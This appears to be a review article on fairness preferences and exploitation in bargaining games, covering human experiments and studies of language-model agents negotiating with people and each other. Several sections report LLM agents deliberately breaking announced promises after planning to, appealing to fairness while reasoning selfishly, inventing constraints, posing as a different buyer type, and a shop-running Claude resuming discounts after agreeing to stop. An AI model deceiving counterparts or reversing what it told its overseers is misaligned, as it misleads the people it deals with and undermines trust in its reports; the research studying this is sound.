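Participants thought the session would end after the second game. Boles and colleagues then told some of them what the stakes or fallbacks had really been, and announced two more games with the same partner. This exposed eleven proposers who had deceived their partners about the stakes. In the next game, these proposers offered half of the $25 on average, and their partners accepted 36 percent of the time. Fourteen other deceivers, whose partners never found out, offered only 45 percent, yet their partners accepted about 80 percent of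 the time. Both groups were small.

Revenge cost responders money. Those who had just learned of a deception earned $6.45 in that game, against $11.05 for those who had been deceived without knowing it, and they didn't recover the money in the last game. In a single encounter, the responder would have been better off not knowing. Punishing liars can only help by deterring people who expect to be exposed, and these proposers told their early lies when they thought there would be no later games in which they could be punished.

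### Cooperating until the end is near

A partner can also appear fair by behaving fairly for a while. Suppose an agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates until its partner defects, and then defects for good. Both sides know there are ten rounds. A selfish partner does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth. It earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 14 for defecting from the start.

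The partner doesn't even need to be confident that the agent is fair. Suppose the agent is of this kind with probability p, and otherwise always defects. If the partner opens by cooperating, it loses 1 point when it has met a defector. When it has met the fair agent, it gains 18 points compared with defecting throughout. For a game of T rounds, the gain is 2(T − 1), so it pays to start by cooperating if

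p > 1 / (2T − 1)

With ten rounds, p only has to be above 1/19, or about 5 percent, so even a small chance of meeting a fair agent is enough to make selfish partners behave well for most of a long game.

The agent can still benefit from a partner that feigns cooperation until the last round. It earns 27 points over the ten rounds, whereas two selfish players who always defect earn 10 each. But if the final round counts ten times as much as the others, the agent still earns 27 points while its partner earns 77. If the final round counts more than 18 times as much, the agent earns less than either player in a selfish pair would.

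The agent can't solve this problem by watching its partner more carefully. A selfish partner and a sincere one behave identically for the first nine rounds, so those rounds are no evidence of what the partner will do in the tenth, though they might easily convince the agent that it will cooperate again. The van Dijk experiment had the same problem on a smaller scale, since self-interested and prosocial proposers offered nearly the same number of chips to anyone who could check.

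Human players tend to stop cooperating towards the end, as most did in the public goods experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected. Some of them may have been selfish players who stopped pretending to be fair. Others may have been fair-minded people who had grown tired of supporting free riders, and we can't tell the two apart from group totals. Carpenter's experiment is more informative because he knew before it started which bargainers were egoists, so he could watch them imitate the others.

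Keeping the end of the interaction unpredictable helps protect the agent. If there is always at least a 50 percent chance of another round of the same size, a partner gains nothing by defecting against an agent that never forgives. But a partner often knows better than the agent when it intends to leave.

### Agents that rely on reported payoffs

Outside a simulator, an agent may have little information beyond what its partner reports. The partner has the same incentive to mislead it as in the experiments with people, because that incentive comes from the payoffs. A seller with α = 1 lowers its minimum price by a third of a unit for each unit by which the buyer lowers its reported value. If the seller believes any report, the buyer can understate its value by much more than the buyers in Huang and colleagues' market, who could only pass for someone with a value of 70. A seller with a cost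 of 10 would sell for 11 if the buyer claimed to value the item at 12.

At that point the envy term no longer protects the agent, but it leaves the agent no worse off than a selfish seller, who would also accept 11. Guilt is more dangerous here because it led the agent to make a gift to the partner who hid 6 of its 10 dollars, which a selfish agent would never have done.

A selfish agent can also lose money by believing a false report. Suppose the agent with β = 0.6 is selling a bicycle for an owner who would accept 100 dollars, and the agent names the price. The buyer would pay up to 200 but claims a limit of 140. The agent splits the apparent gain and asks for 120 instead of 150, which loses the owner 30 dollars. A selfish agent that believed the same claim would ask for about 140 instead of 200, a loss of 60. The fair agent gets the lower price whether or not the buyer lies, but the selfish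 agent loses more to the lie. Gullibility is therefore a separate weakness from the preference for equal payoffs, and a test that gives false reports only to fair agents could not distinguish the two.

Reciprocity doesn't solve the problem, because a partner who understates the stakes also understates how much more it could have offered. An offer of 20 units then looks like the most a poor buyer could offer.

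An agent that simply applies the Fehr–Schmidt formula is unlikely to do some of what people did in the experiments. It wouldn't punish an exposed liar, because it gives an even split the same score whether or not the partner lied in the previous deal. In the third of Boles and colleagues' games, that would have saved responders a good deal of money. A partner would also have nothing to fear from exposure, except that the agent might stop believing its reports. The agent also wouldn't excuse a buyer who didn't know its costs. Language models are harder to predict, because they have learned from text by people who do resent lies and excuse ignorance.

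Whether an agent would give low offers the benefit of the doubt, as the human sellers did, probably depends on how the fairness term is calculated during training. If the term uses the partner's true payoff, an agent that trusts false reports will receive unexpected penalties and can learn to be sceptical, provided it meets liars in training. If the term uses the agent's own estimate of that payoff, and training can change the estimate, the agent will receive a higher reward for the same deal if it comes to believe its partner is poor. It would then have the same reason as Huang and colleagues' sellers to believe the flattering story, and its material payoff would suffer without the loss being reflected in its reward.

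An experiment could settle much of this by putting trained agents in the seller's role in Huang and colleagues' market. One group of sellers would be selfish and another would have a fairness term. Within each group, some sellers would see the buyer's true value, some would see only a value the buyer reports, and some would see neither. The experimenter would then freeze each seller and train a new buyer against it, rewarding the buyer only for its own material payoff and letting it report any value. The seller should set the price in half the trials, so that guilt can affect the outcome.

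The experimenter should compare how much material payoff each seller loses when a report replaces the true value. If sellers with a fairness term lose more than selfish ones, the buyers are exploiting fairness. If both lose about the same, the weakness is trust in unverified reports, and removing the fairness term wouldn't fix it. The experimenter should also retrain the sellers against lying buyers and repeat the test, as Savcı did with exploiters. Revealing the buyer's true value after a random fraction of trades would show how often a seller needs to check reports before lying stops being profitable.

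## Do people take advantage of AI agents that are fair or kind?

Many people hold back somewhat when they could safely take more from another person. They may hold back less with an AI agent, because it may not be someone who can be treated unfairly.

### Kindness that people didn't return

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people take advantage of cooperative AI agents, in nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people from an online labour market. Each person played one game once, for money, and knew whether the other player was a human or an AI agent. The AI agents cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

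In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. The prisoner's dilemma uses the same four payoffs. Chicken is similar, except that mutual defection gives both players 0 and a lone cooperator gets 20. In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 100 each and a defector always gets 50, so defecting against a cooperator earns less than cooperating.

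| Game and role | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, but only where defecting against a cooperator would earn them more. The gap was largest for second players in the Trust game, who already knew that the other side had trusted them. Distrust doesn't explain the gap, because people expected about as much cooperation from AI agents as from humans. In the Stag Hunt, defecting would have put people ahead of the AI agent but earned them fewer points, and few did it, which suggests that they weren't simply trying to beat a machine.

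Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a second player returns the trust if their guilt parameter, β, is above 0.3. Three quarters of people acted as if their β exceeded that level when the first player was human, but only a third did when it was an AI. An AI first player that trusted people earned about 24 points on average, less than the 30 it could have earned by ending the game. It would have earned about 53 if people had treated it like a human.

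Trusting someone isn't necessarily kind, since a selfish first player would also do it if the odds were good enough. Karpus and colleagues designed another game, Reciprocity, to address this, and 326 people took part. The first player can pass the decision to the second, who can pass it back. If that happens, the first player either splits four stars equally or takes them all, with each star worth 50 cents. Passing the decision back is kind because the second player gains nothing by it, even if the first player shares, and risks ending up with nothing.

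Of the people who received this kindness from a human, 43 percent shared the stars, compared with 22 percent of those who received it from an AI agent. An agent that passed therefore earned about 22 cents on average, when it could have secured at least a dollar by stopping. People who took everything felt significantly less guilty if they had taken it from an AI.

Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust game and Chicken with 636 people, changing how they described the AI. They told half the participants that the agent earned money for the institution it represented, and told the other half nothing about how it reasoned. People still exploited the agent in the Trust game. The effect was weaker in Chicken, where people cooperated more than before.

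None of these agents had a fairness term. In the Trust game, the second player had nothing to predict because the agent had already moved, and the agent had no later round in which to respond. The experiments therefore measure how willing people are to take advantage of a machine, but give little evidence of how well people could find a trained agent's weaknesses.

### Japan and the United States

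Willingness to exploit machines seems to vary by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans from the original experiments.

In Japan, 66 percent of second players in the Trust game cooperated with humans and 56 percent with AI agents, compared with 75 and 34 percent in the United States. An AI agent would therefore gain by trusting Japanese players, earning about 39 points on average, but lose by trusting American ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese cooperation rates were 41 percent with humans and 42 percent with AI agents.

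The data are too weak to support the abstract's claim that exploitation is absent in Japan. The researchers calculated that the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it observed there. The difference between the countries is clear in the trust game but could be due to chance in the prisoner's dilemma.

Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner also felt less guilty if it was an AI, rating their guilt at 0.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.5 if it was a human. Japanese players averaged 2.5 for an AI and felt about as guilty for exploiting a human. These results fit the idea that guilt restrains people, but players rated their guilt only after seeing the outcome, and the averages leave out people whose guilt had stopped them from defecting.

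The AI's points also benefited nobody. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew that another person would get its payoff. A buyer might therefore treat an agent selling someone's bicycle better than these players treated the AI, but probably only while thinking about the bicycle's owner. Telling Americans that the agent earned money for an institution hadn't protected it from exploitation.

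### Fair agents that put themselves first

People don't automatically treat AI agents better when the agents are more fluent. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports that when people's partner was an AI, they made choices that reduced payoffs in all five games tested, including a trust game and an ultimatum game. But Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* that an agent's character can make a large difference to how people treat it.

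In one experiment, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Before choosing, partners sent each other two messages. Players earned 70 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10. The partners were either other students or agents running on the language model GPT-4, prompted with a cooperative, selfish or fair persona. Half the students knew whether their partners were humans or machines, and the rest knew only that a partner could be either.

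Among students who knew whether their partner was a human or an AI, cooperation was 0.11 standard deviations lower with fair agents than with humans, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 0.52 standard deviations lower with cooperative agents and 0.97 lower with selfish ones. Such a shortfall is usually called a "machine penalty", and there appears to have been none for fair agents. But with 144 students in each group, the data can't rule out a penalty of about a third of a standard deviation.

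The pattern was similar but weaker among students who didn't know whether their partners were humans or machines. Compared with play against humans, cooperation was 0.07 standard deviations lower with fair agents, 0.19 lower with cooperative ones and 0.46 lower with selfish ones. Perhaps people exploit kindness more readily when they are sure it comes from a machine. But the students in this group who played humans also knew that their partner might be a machine, which may have made them cooperate less and so narrowed the gaps.

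Students who knew their partners were fair agents cooperated as often as students paired with humans, but they agreed to cooperate more often and broke those agreements more often. They did so even though they rated the fair agents as fairer and more trustworthy than the human partners.

The prompt for the "fair" agent, published in an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Song and colleagues' *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), described it as motivated to maximize its own payoff, concerned about fairness, and inclined to put its own feelings and benefits ahead of its partner's. The agent wasn't trained with a fairness term, so the result may not carry over to agents that learned fairness from a reward.

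### Broken promises

The cooperative agents kept their promises, the fair agents broke theirs occasionally, and the selfish agents broke theirs frequently. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to the data from all three, relating how often students cooperated to how often the agents they met broke promises. Cooperation rises with broken promises, then falls, then levels off at a low rate. Based on the published coefficients, cooperation peaks when about 18 percent of promises are broken and is lowest at about 90 percent. If the model uses the usual log-odds scale, the odds that a student cooperates are about 27 percent higher at the peak than with an agent that never breaks a promise.

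The agents at the left end of the curve are mostly cooperative, those near the peak mostly fair, and those at the right end mostly selfish. The curve may therefore only restate the difference between the three personas, which could have causes other than broken promises, such as the wording of their messages. The findings, which Wang and colleagues describe as correlations, don't show that agents should break 18 percent of their promises.

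The agents' preference for fairness may also have led them to break promises. Experts who read the agents' reasoning attributed the breaches mainly to a fear that the partner would defect and a dislike of unequal payoffs. An agent that follows the Fehr–Schmidt formula can break promises for the same reasons. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, it cooperates in this game only if it thinks its partner is more than about 76 percent likely to cooperate. If it is less confident than that after exchanging messages, it defects, even if it agreed to cooperate.

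The fair agents also could not have succeeded by deterring selfish students. Both players moved at the same time and never met again, so a student always earned more by defecting, 10 points more against a cooperator and 30 more against a defector. The less sure a student was that the agent would cooperate, the more the student could expect to gain by defecting. If unpredictability helped the fair agents, it must have changed how students saw them, perhaps by making them seem more human or less like pushovers.

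### Guilt, norms and intelligence

Lower guilt towards machines could explain why Americans exploited AI agents more than humans. But lower guilt alone doesn't explain why Chinese students cooperated more with fair agents than with cooperative ones. The students rated all three kinds of agent as less able to feel than humans, and the cooperative agents did nothing to make exploiting them seem deserved.

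Wang and colleagues favour an explanation based on reciprocity. People are willing to cooperate without any material incentive, but expect others to stop cooperating with anyone who doesn't cooperate in return. The fair agents came closest to behaving this way, so students may have treated them as members of a group where cooperation is normal.

The survey answers partly support this. When students guessed how often others in their group had cooperated, with a bonus for accuracy, those paired with fair agents guessed highest, even higher than those paired with humans. Students paired with cooperative agents were split between expecting others to reciprocate and expecting them to take advantage. Of all the survey answers, these guesses were the most closely related to a student's own cooperation. Among students who made similar guesses, cooperation did not differ significantly between the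 three kinds of agent.

So the fair agents' advantage may have come through students' beliefs about what other people do. But students made their guesses after playing, and those who had cooperated throughout may have assumed that others had too. Some of the groups with similar guesses were also small, which makes real differences between the agents easy to miss.

Perceived intelligence was the next strongest predictor of cooperation with agents, well ahead of perceived fairness, while perceived trustworthiness was not a significant predictor. A student might see an agent that never protects itself as stupid and therefore acceptable to exploit. However, the correlation between an agent's perceived intelligence and its rate of broken promises was only 0.11, so broken promises account for about 1 percent of the variation in perceived intelligence. Perceived intelligence may well affect cooperation,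 but something other than broken promises made most agents seem intelligent.

### When the agent can retaliate

Players can deter exploitation when they meet the same partner repeatedly. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2. After each round there was an 80 percent chance of another. Each player got 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing.

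The model's behaviour was closest to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. It rarely defected first, and when a person defected, it punished for longer than people do. A person who always cooperates with a strict tit-for-tat player earns 150 points over a game of average length, and one who always defects earns 105. Always defecting would earn 185 against an agent that always cooperates. Retaliation therefore makes cooperation the better choice even for a purely selfish player.

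People who couldn't talk to the model cooperated in only 49 percent of rounds, so retaliation wasn't enough by itself. Cooperation rose to 84 percent with a single chat before each game and to 85 percent with a chat before every round. One likely reason is that the model followed the rules it stated, so people could find out in advance what it would do. This fits the argument that a commitment protects an agent only if partners know about it. But talking also increases cooperation between humans, so the chats may have worked partly through the promises people made, which they nearly always kept.

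With chats before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with another person, although by the last three games the difference could have been due to chance. The machine penalty was therefore absent when players chatted. It is unclear whether there was one without the chats, because no pairs of humans played without chatting.

People's strategies suggest that they didn't treat the model as easy to exploit. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that, with chats before every round, 40 percent of people facing the model cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15 percent of those facing a human. These estimates are rough because unconditional cooperation is hard to tell apart from conditional cooperation when hardly anyone defects. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. The experiment had no version of the model that kept cooperating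 after every defection, so it doesn't show how many people would have taken the 185 points.

### Cars that give way

Self-driving cars brake for safety rather than fairness, but other road users can exploit them in the same way as an unconditionally kind agent, because anyone who knows that the car will stop can go first. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) looked for this behavior in recordings made by Waymo's self-driving cars. It compared 706 cases in which a driver cut in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 in which a driver cut in front of another vehicle nearby.

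The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of the others. Gaps under 10 metres made up 68 percent of cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 52 percent in front of the others. But the most dangerous gaps, those under 5 metres, were less common with the Waymo car, at 9 percent compared with 14 percent.

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know won't contest the gap, or they may have correctly judged that its smooth braking makes a shorter gap safe. The researchers think the drivers' speed points to exploitation, because the typical driver who cut in was going 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car, compared with 3.8 km/h faster than other vehicles. But the extra speed could equally mean that these drivers needed less room, since the gap grows as they pull away. In 91 percent of the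 Waymo cases, the Waymo car wasn't closing on the car that cut in. Most of the difference in gaps remained when the researchers compared only vehicles that were cut off at similar speeds, but the drivers' greater speed relative to the Waymo car could still explain it.

The Waymo car slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after a cut-in, and other vehicles by 1.4 km/h. If this is exploitation, each cut-in slows the car only slightly. A car that stops for everybody on a crowded street could lose more, because pedestrians can learn to step out every time and the car may hardly move. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem.

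Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a vehicle that doesn't always yield. At each step it randomly goes fast or slow. It becomes more likely to slow down as a collision gets closer, but it always has some chance of keeping going. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times, knowing that it might let them pass or try to go first. They became steadily more likely to yield as they neared the collision point, and nearly all would have yielded by the end of the approach if the vehicle hadn't.

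Pedestrians went first in 57 percent of the conflicts. That figure is weak evidence of who was tougher, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer or further away after each crossing to keep the contest even. The experiment also had no always-yielding vehicle for comparison, and the vehicle it tested moved at only 0.2 metres per second.

The pedestrians involved in the three emergency stops said they had deliberately tested the safety operator, who rode in the vehicle and could cut its power. They said they would have been less aggressive without an operator. The vehicle's own rule was hard to exploit, but the pedestrians had found a more predictable rule to rely on, that a human would never let the vehicle hit them.

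People can also learn to ignore a car that only appears assertive. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes simulated drives in which autonomous cars used game theory to influence human drivers. This worked at first, but over repeated encounters people increasingly passed the cars instead of yielding.

### Separating fairness from unpredictability

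This evidence moderately favours the view that whether people exploit a fair agent depends on whether its fairness responds to how they behave. Agents did poorly when they cooperated unconditionally with Chinese students and when they acted kindly before Americans chose. GPT-5.2 retaliated and did well once people could talk to it. The view that fair agents are easy targets therefore holds, at least in some countries, for agents that are kind whatever people do. The evidence mostly doesn't test whether an agent can protect itself by refusing unfair deals, because few of these agents could refuse anything. Strict AI responders did make proposers fair in simulations, but those proposers were simulated people.

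None of the experiments varied only the agent's rule. A better experiment would have people play with four agents that write equally good messages. The first would always cooperate, the second would always defect, and the third would have a trained fairness term and cooperate only when it expected cooperation in return. The fourth would break promises as often as the third, but at random. If people cooperated as much with the fourth agent as with the third, the fair persona's success would owe more to its occasional broken promises than to its fairness.

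Half the participants should also know exactly which rule their partner follows. An agent protected by its fairness should lose little when people know its rule, and might even gain, whereas one that relied on people not knowing its rule should do worse. Each agent should play both single and repeated games, sometimes earning money for a named person, to separate fear of retaliation from guilt. The main outcome should be the agent's material payoff compared with that of the agent that always defects, because people may cooperate as often with a fair agent as with a human and still leave it worse off than a selfish one.

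## Do AI agents take advantage of fair partners?

An agent trained to prefer fair outcomes may deal with other AI agents as often as with people. To exploit it deliberately, another agent has to work out what the fair agent values, use that knowledge to get better terms, and possibly lie. Today's language models are better at some of these than others.

Most of the models in the experiments below have no explicit fairness term. Any fairness they show comes from their training text, from training to be helpful, or from a prompt, so the evidence may not carry over to agents with a fairness reward. Their fair-seeming behaviour also depends heavily on instructions and training. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies in which language models refused low offers in the ultimatum game, as people do, unless the prompt told them to act as purely rational maximizers.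 *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning a model to maximize its own reward made its deals lopsided.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B bargain over a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, colour and warranty, and each side had private weights for how much each term mattered. In some negotiations, one or both sides also received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations. Each side's score ran from 0, for a contract no better than walking away, to 1, for its ideal contract.

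| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The models understood the lists. By halfway through the negotiation, buyers who had a list were correct in more than 70 percent of their stated beliefs about the seller's priorities. But when only the seller had a list, the buyer's score rose and the seller's fell. The seller's drop is small enough to be chance, though the seller clearly didn't gain from having the list.

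These scores appear to cover only completed deals. If each failed negotiation counts as 0, giving the seller a list lowers the seller's average score from 0.39 to 0.31 and leaves the buyer's at about 0.56.

In their offers, sellers tended to move towards what they believed the buyer wanted without getting much that they valued in return, whereas buyers tended to hold out. When the two sides wanted different options for features such as the model, interior or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't charge noticeably more for the car. Cosentino and colleagues then made both sides name a concession and a demand before every offer. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent.

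So the sellers behaved somewhat like agents with a prosocial term, although nobody had given them one. The buyers profited mainly by conceding less, which requires no insight into the seller.

### Stronger and weaker bargainers

A model can also do well by bargaining hard with everyone. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) compared six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In one game, a seller with a cost of 40 negotiated with a buyer who valued the item at 60. Each model played this game 120 times in each role, 20 times against each of the six models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one that tended to out-earn its opponents both as buyer and as seller, while GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles.

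The same pair stood out in an ultimatum game with several rounds of offers, where Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 83.35 on average as proposer against GPT-4.1 mini. The original version of this game has 100 dollars at stake, and with those stakes a proposer who takes 83.35 leaves the responder about a sixth. A Fehr–Schmidt responder accepts a sixth only if its α, the weight it puts on getting less than the other player, is 0.25 or less. If most of the deals were near the average, any dislike of unfair offers that GPT-4.1 mini had learned from text protected it very little.

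Ríos and colleagues also argue that opening offers have too much influence. In 100 games where each model played against itself, the rank correlation between the opening and final price was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those figures probably exaggerate the effect, because they expressed both prices as positions between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, which changed from game to game. Even if every seller opened at 55 and every pair settled on 50, the two positions would be correlated.

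The car negotiations are better evidence. Across 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than either side's weight on price. This doesn't prove that the opening offer caused the result, because a tough seller may both open high and concede little. If the opening offer did cause it, a partner could exploit a model by naming an extreme price first, whether or not the model cared about fairness.

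Differences between models also affect the prices of real goods. Anthropic ran its Project Deal marketplace four times in parallel, with the same 69 employees. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 when selling, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These gaps are large relative to the median price of $12.

But the more capable model doesn't always get the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) used nine models from three companies to run 9,840 negotiations in which a seller and a buyer agreed on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's flagship, though highly capable, kept only 27 percent when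 it sold to other companies' flagships.

The generous sellers in the car experiment were Qwen models too, so their generosity may partly be a habit of that family. (Cosentino and colleagues also ran the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.)

### Fair prompts and hard-luck stories

A more direct test sets a fair agent against a selfish one. Piche and colleagues matched trained cooperators with a selfish agent in Trust-and-Split, and the cooperators did badly. Most later tests have relied on prompts. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote seven prompts for a buyer and a seller and tried them in every combination. One told the model to value fairness, and others told it to be fully rational, cunning, desperate or emotionally reactive, or to play tit-for-tat. No prompt was best against every opponent. Experience didn't help much. When two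 copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash played 20 games in a row, an agent usually earned about as much in the last five as in the first five.

Liu and colleagues then let the agent practise against a second model, which learns to imitate the opponent from the record of past games. Before each move, the agent generates several strategies, tests each against the imitation, and uses the one that earns the most. This significantly improved its results over repeated games. A partner facing a fair agent could use the same method to find out what the agent will accept, without needing a copy of it. The informed car sellers knew the other side's preferences, and this method supplies much of what they lacked to turn that knowledge into a profitable offer.

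Owners' instructions made less difference in Project Deal. Some employees wanted their agents to be nice, and others told them to lowball. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. After accounting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on sale prices or on the chance of a sale, though it could easily have missed a modest effect in a market this small.

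As early as 2024, Bianchi and colleagues found that a model could get better results when prompted to act cunning or to appeal to sympathy by acting desperate. They tested this in NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games that they built and that Ríos and colleagues later reused. Liu and colleagues' tests suggest that the benefit depends on the opponent.

Project Deal produced a natural example when one employee asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent told a seller that a bike would turn everything around for a "poor, tired cowboy". The seller's agent, running on Opus, had asked for $75 for the broken folding bike. The cowboy offered $55, and they settled on $65. In another run, Haiku represented the same seller and sold the same buyer the bike for $38. Nobody tested the purchase without the cowboy persona, so the story may have had no effect in either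 run, but the choice of model seems to have mattered more.

Models also talk about fairness while pursuing their own interests. Liang and Xu used another language model to compare what the bargainers said with their private reasoning. It flagged 56.5 percent of 13,023 turns for appealing to fairness in public while reasoning in purely self-interested terms, 14.1 percent for hiding profits, and 9.4 percent for inventing constraints. No humans validated these labels, which Liang and Xu call exploratory. A selfish bargainer can also truthfully call its offer fair, and that turn would still be flagged.

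Outright deception about the buyer's situation was much rarer. Buyers with high demand posed as buyers with low demand in 4.0 percent of their messages, while buyers with low demand posed as buyers with high demand in 1.4 percent of theirs. The difference is in the same direction as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where richer buyers passed for poorer ones.

When offers and messages are considered together, 11.1 percent of the flagship models' turns as buyers fit a strategy of imitating the other type of buyer, compared with 4.5 percent for the weakest models. More capable models may therefore be more inclined to imitate, though they didn't do it very shrewdly. In theory, buyers with high demand have more reason to imitate when delay reduces their payoff more, but the models did it about half as often in that case.

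It is unclear whether any of this talk improves an agent's share. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 40 to 64 percent in games between copies of GPT-4o-mini, and from 42 to 51 percent with GPT-5-mini. With Google's two stronger models, sellers gained instead. Conversation clearly affects the split, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of appeals to fairness.

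### What a promise is worth

A partner can lie by misstating its payoffs, or by promising to cooperate and then defecting. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind of lie in six games with groups of five agents, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, the agents made private plans, announced their moves in turn and then chose what to do. The study covered 126 combinations of game and group, each with 20 trials of ten rounds.

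The clearest results come from the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap one is worth 5 and adds 2. Ordering the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment for an extra payment of 1.2, so it is the better choice whatever the others order. But if all five order it, each gains only 2 after paying, compared with 3 if they all order the cheap dish.

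A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. These payoffs are consistent with the majority always ordering the expensive dish and the Llama agent ordering the cheap one in about 31 percent of rounds with GPT and 52 percent with Claude. A selfish agent in its place would have ordered the expensive dish every time and earned 2 per round.

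The Llama agent apparently believed the others when they announced cheap orders. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth, although every agent saw the results and rated the others' trustworthiness after each round. An agent that stopped cooperating after a few betrayals would have limited its losses.

The GPT and Claude agents may not have been targeting the Llama agent, since they ordered the expensive dish whatever it announced. The prompts had also told all the agents to maximize their own outcomes. When GPT and Claude agents played each other, both ordered the expensive dish and earned 2. At first they announced that they would order the cheap dish in about nine cases out of ten, but by the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive one.

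How often agents break their word doesn't show whether they are exploiting anyone. In single-model groups, GPT agents broke 96.7 percent of their announcements in this game and Llama agents broke 98.4 percent. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99.

In the conditions where agents broke the most announcements, they had already recorded more than 90 percent of those breaches in their private plans. This looks like deliberate deception, but the prompt may have encouraged it by asking the agents separately what they would do and what they would say, then showing them their plans again before the final choice.

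Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same six games in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* but assigned the promises. They told each of nine models what it had supposedly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked for its move. On average, the models broke 56.6 percent of the promises.

The tests went through every possible promise, so a model that ignored its promise would still keep some by coincidence. It would keep half in the three games with two options and a sixth in the three games with six options, breaking 66.7 percent on average. GPT-5-mini broke exactly 66.7 percent at every group size, and most of the other models weren't far below this, although Qwen3-30B broke only 29.4 percent. Many of the models may therefore simply have ignored promises they had never made. This would also explain why, in most cases, their written reasoning showed little or no awareness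 of breaking a promise.

The breakdown by consequences is more relevant to exploitation. Models broke promises 38.4 percent of the time when they could gain at the group's expense, and 72.9 percent of the time when they could gain without harming the group. The gap may reflect some restraint, but it may also reflect differences between the games, because the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different ones.

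Talk can also help models cooperate. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small open models played 19,200 repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. In half of the games, the players exchanged one-sentence messages before each move. The messages weren't binding, but they raised the share of rounds in which both players cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. Average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round. None of these models played against a partner trained to exploit it, so the gains may not last against one. The Llama agent's reliance on announcements was likewise harmless until it played against agents that didn't do what they announced.

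### The shop that gave discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025, setting prices and chatting with customers. Customers who did little more than ask got numerous discount codes and free items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a 25 percent staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff, Claude agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

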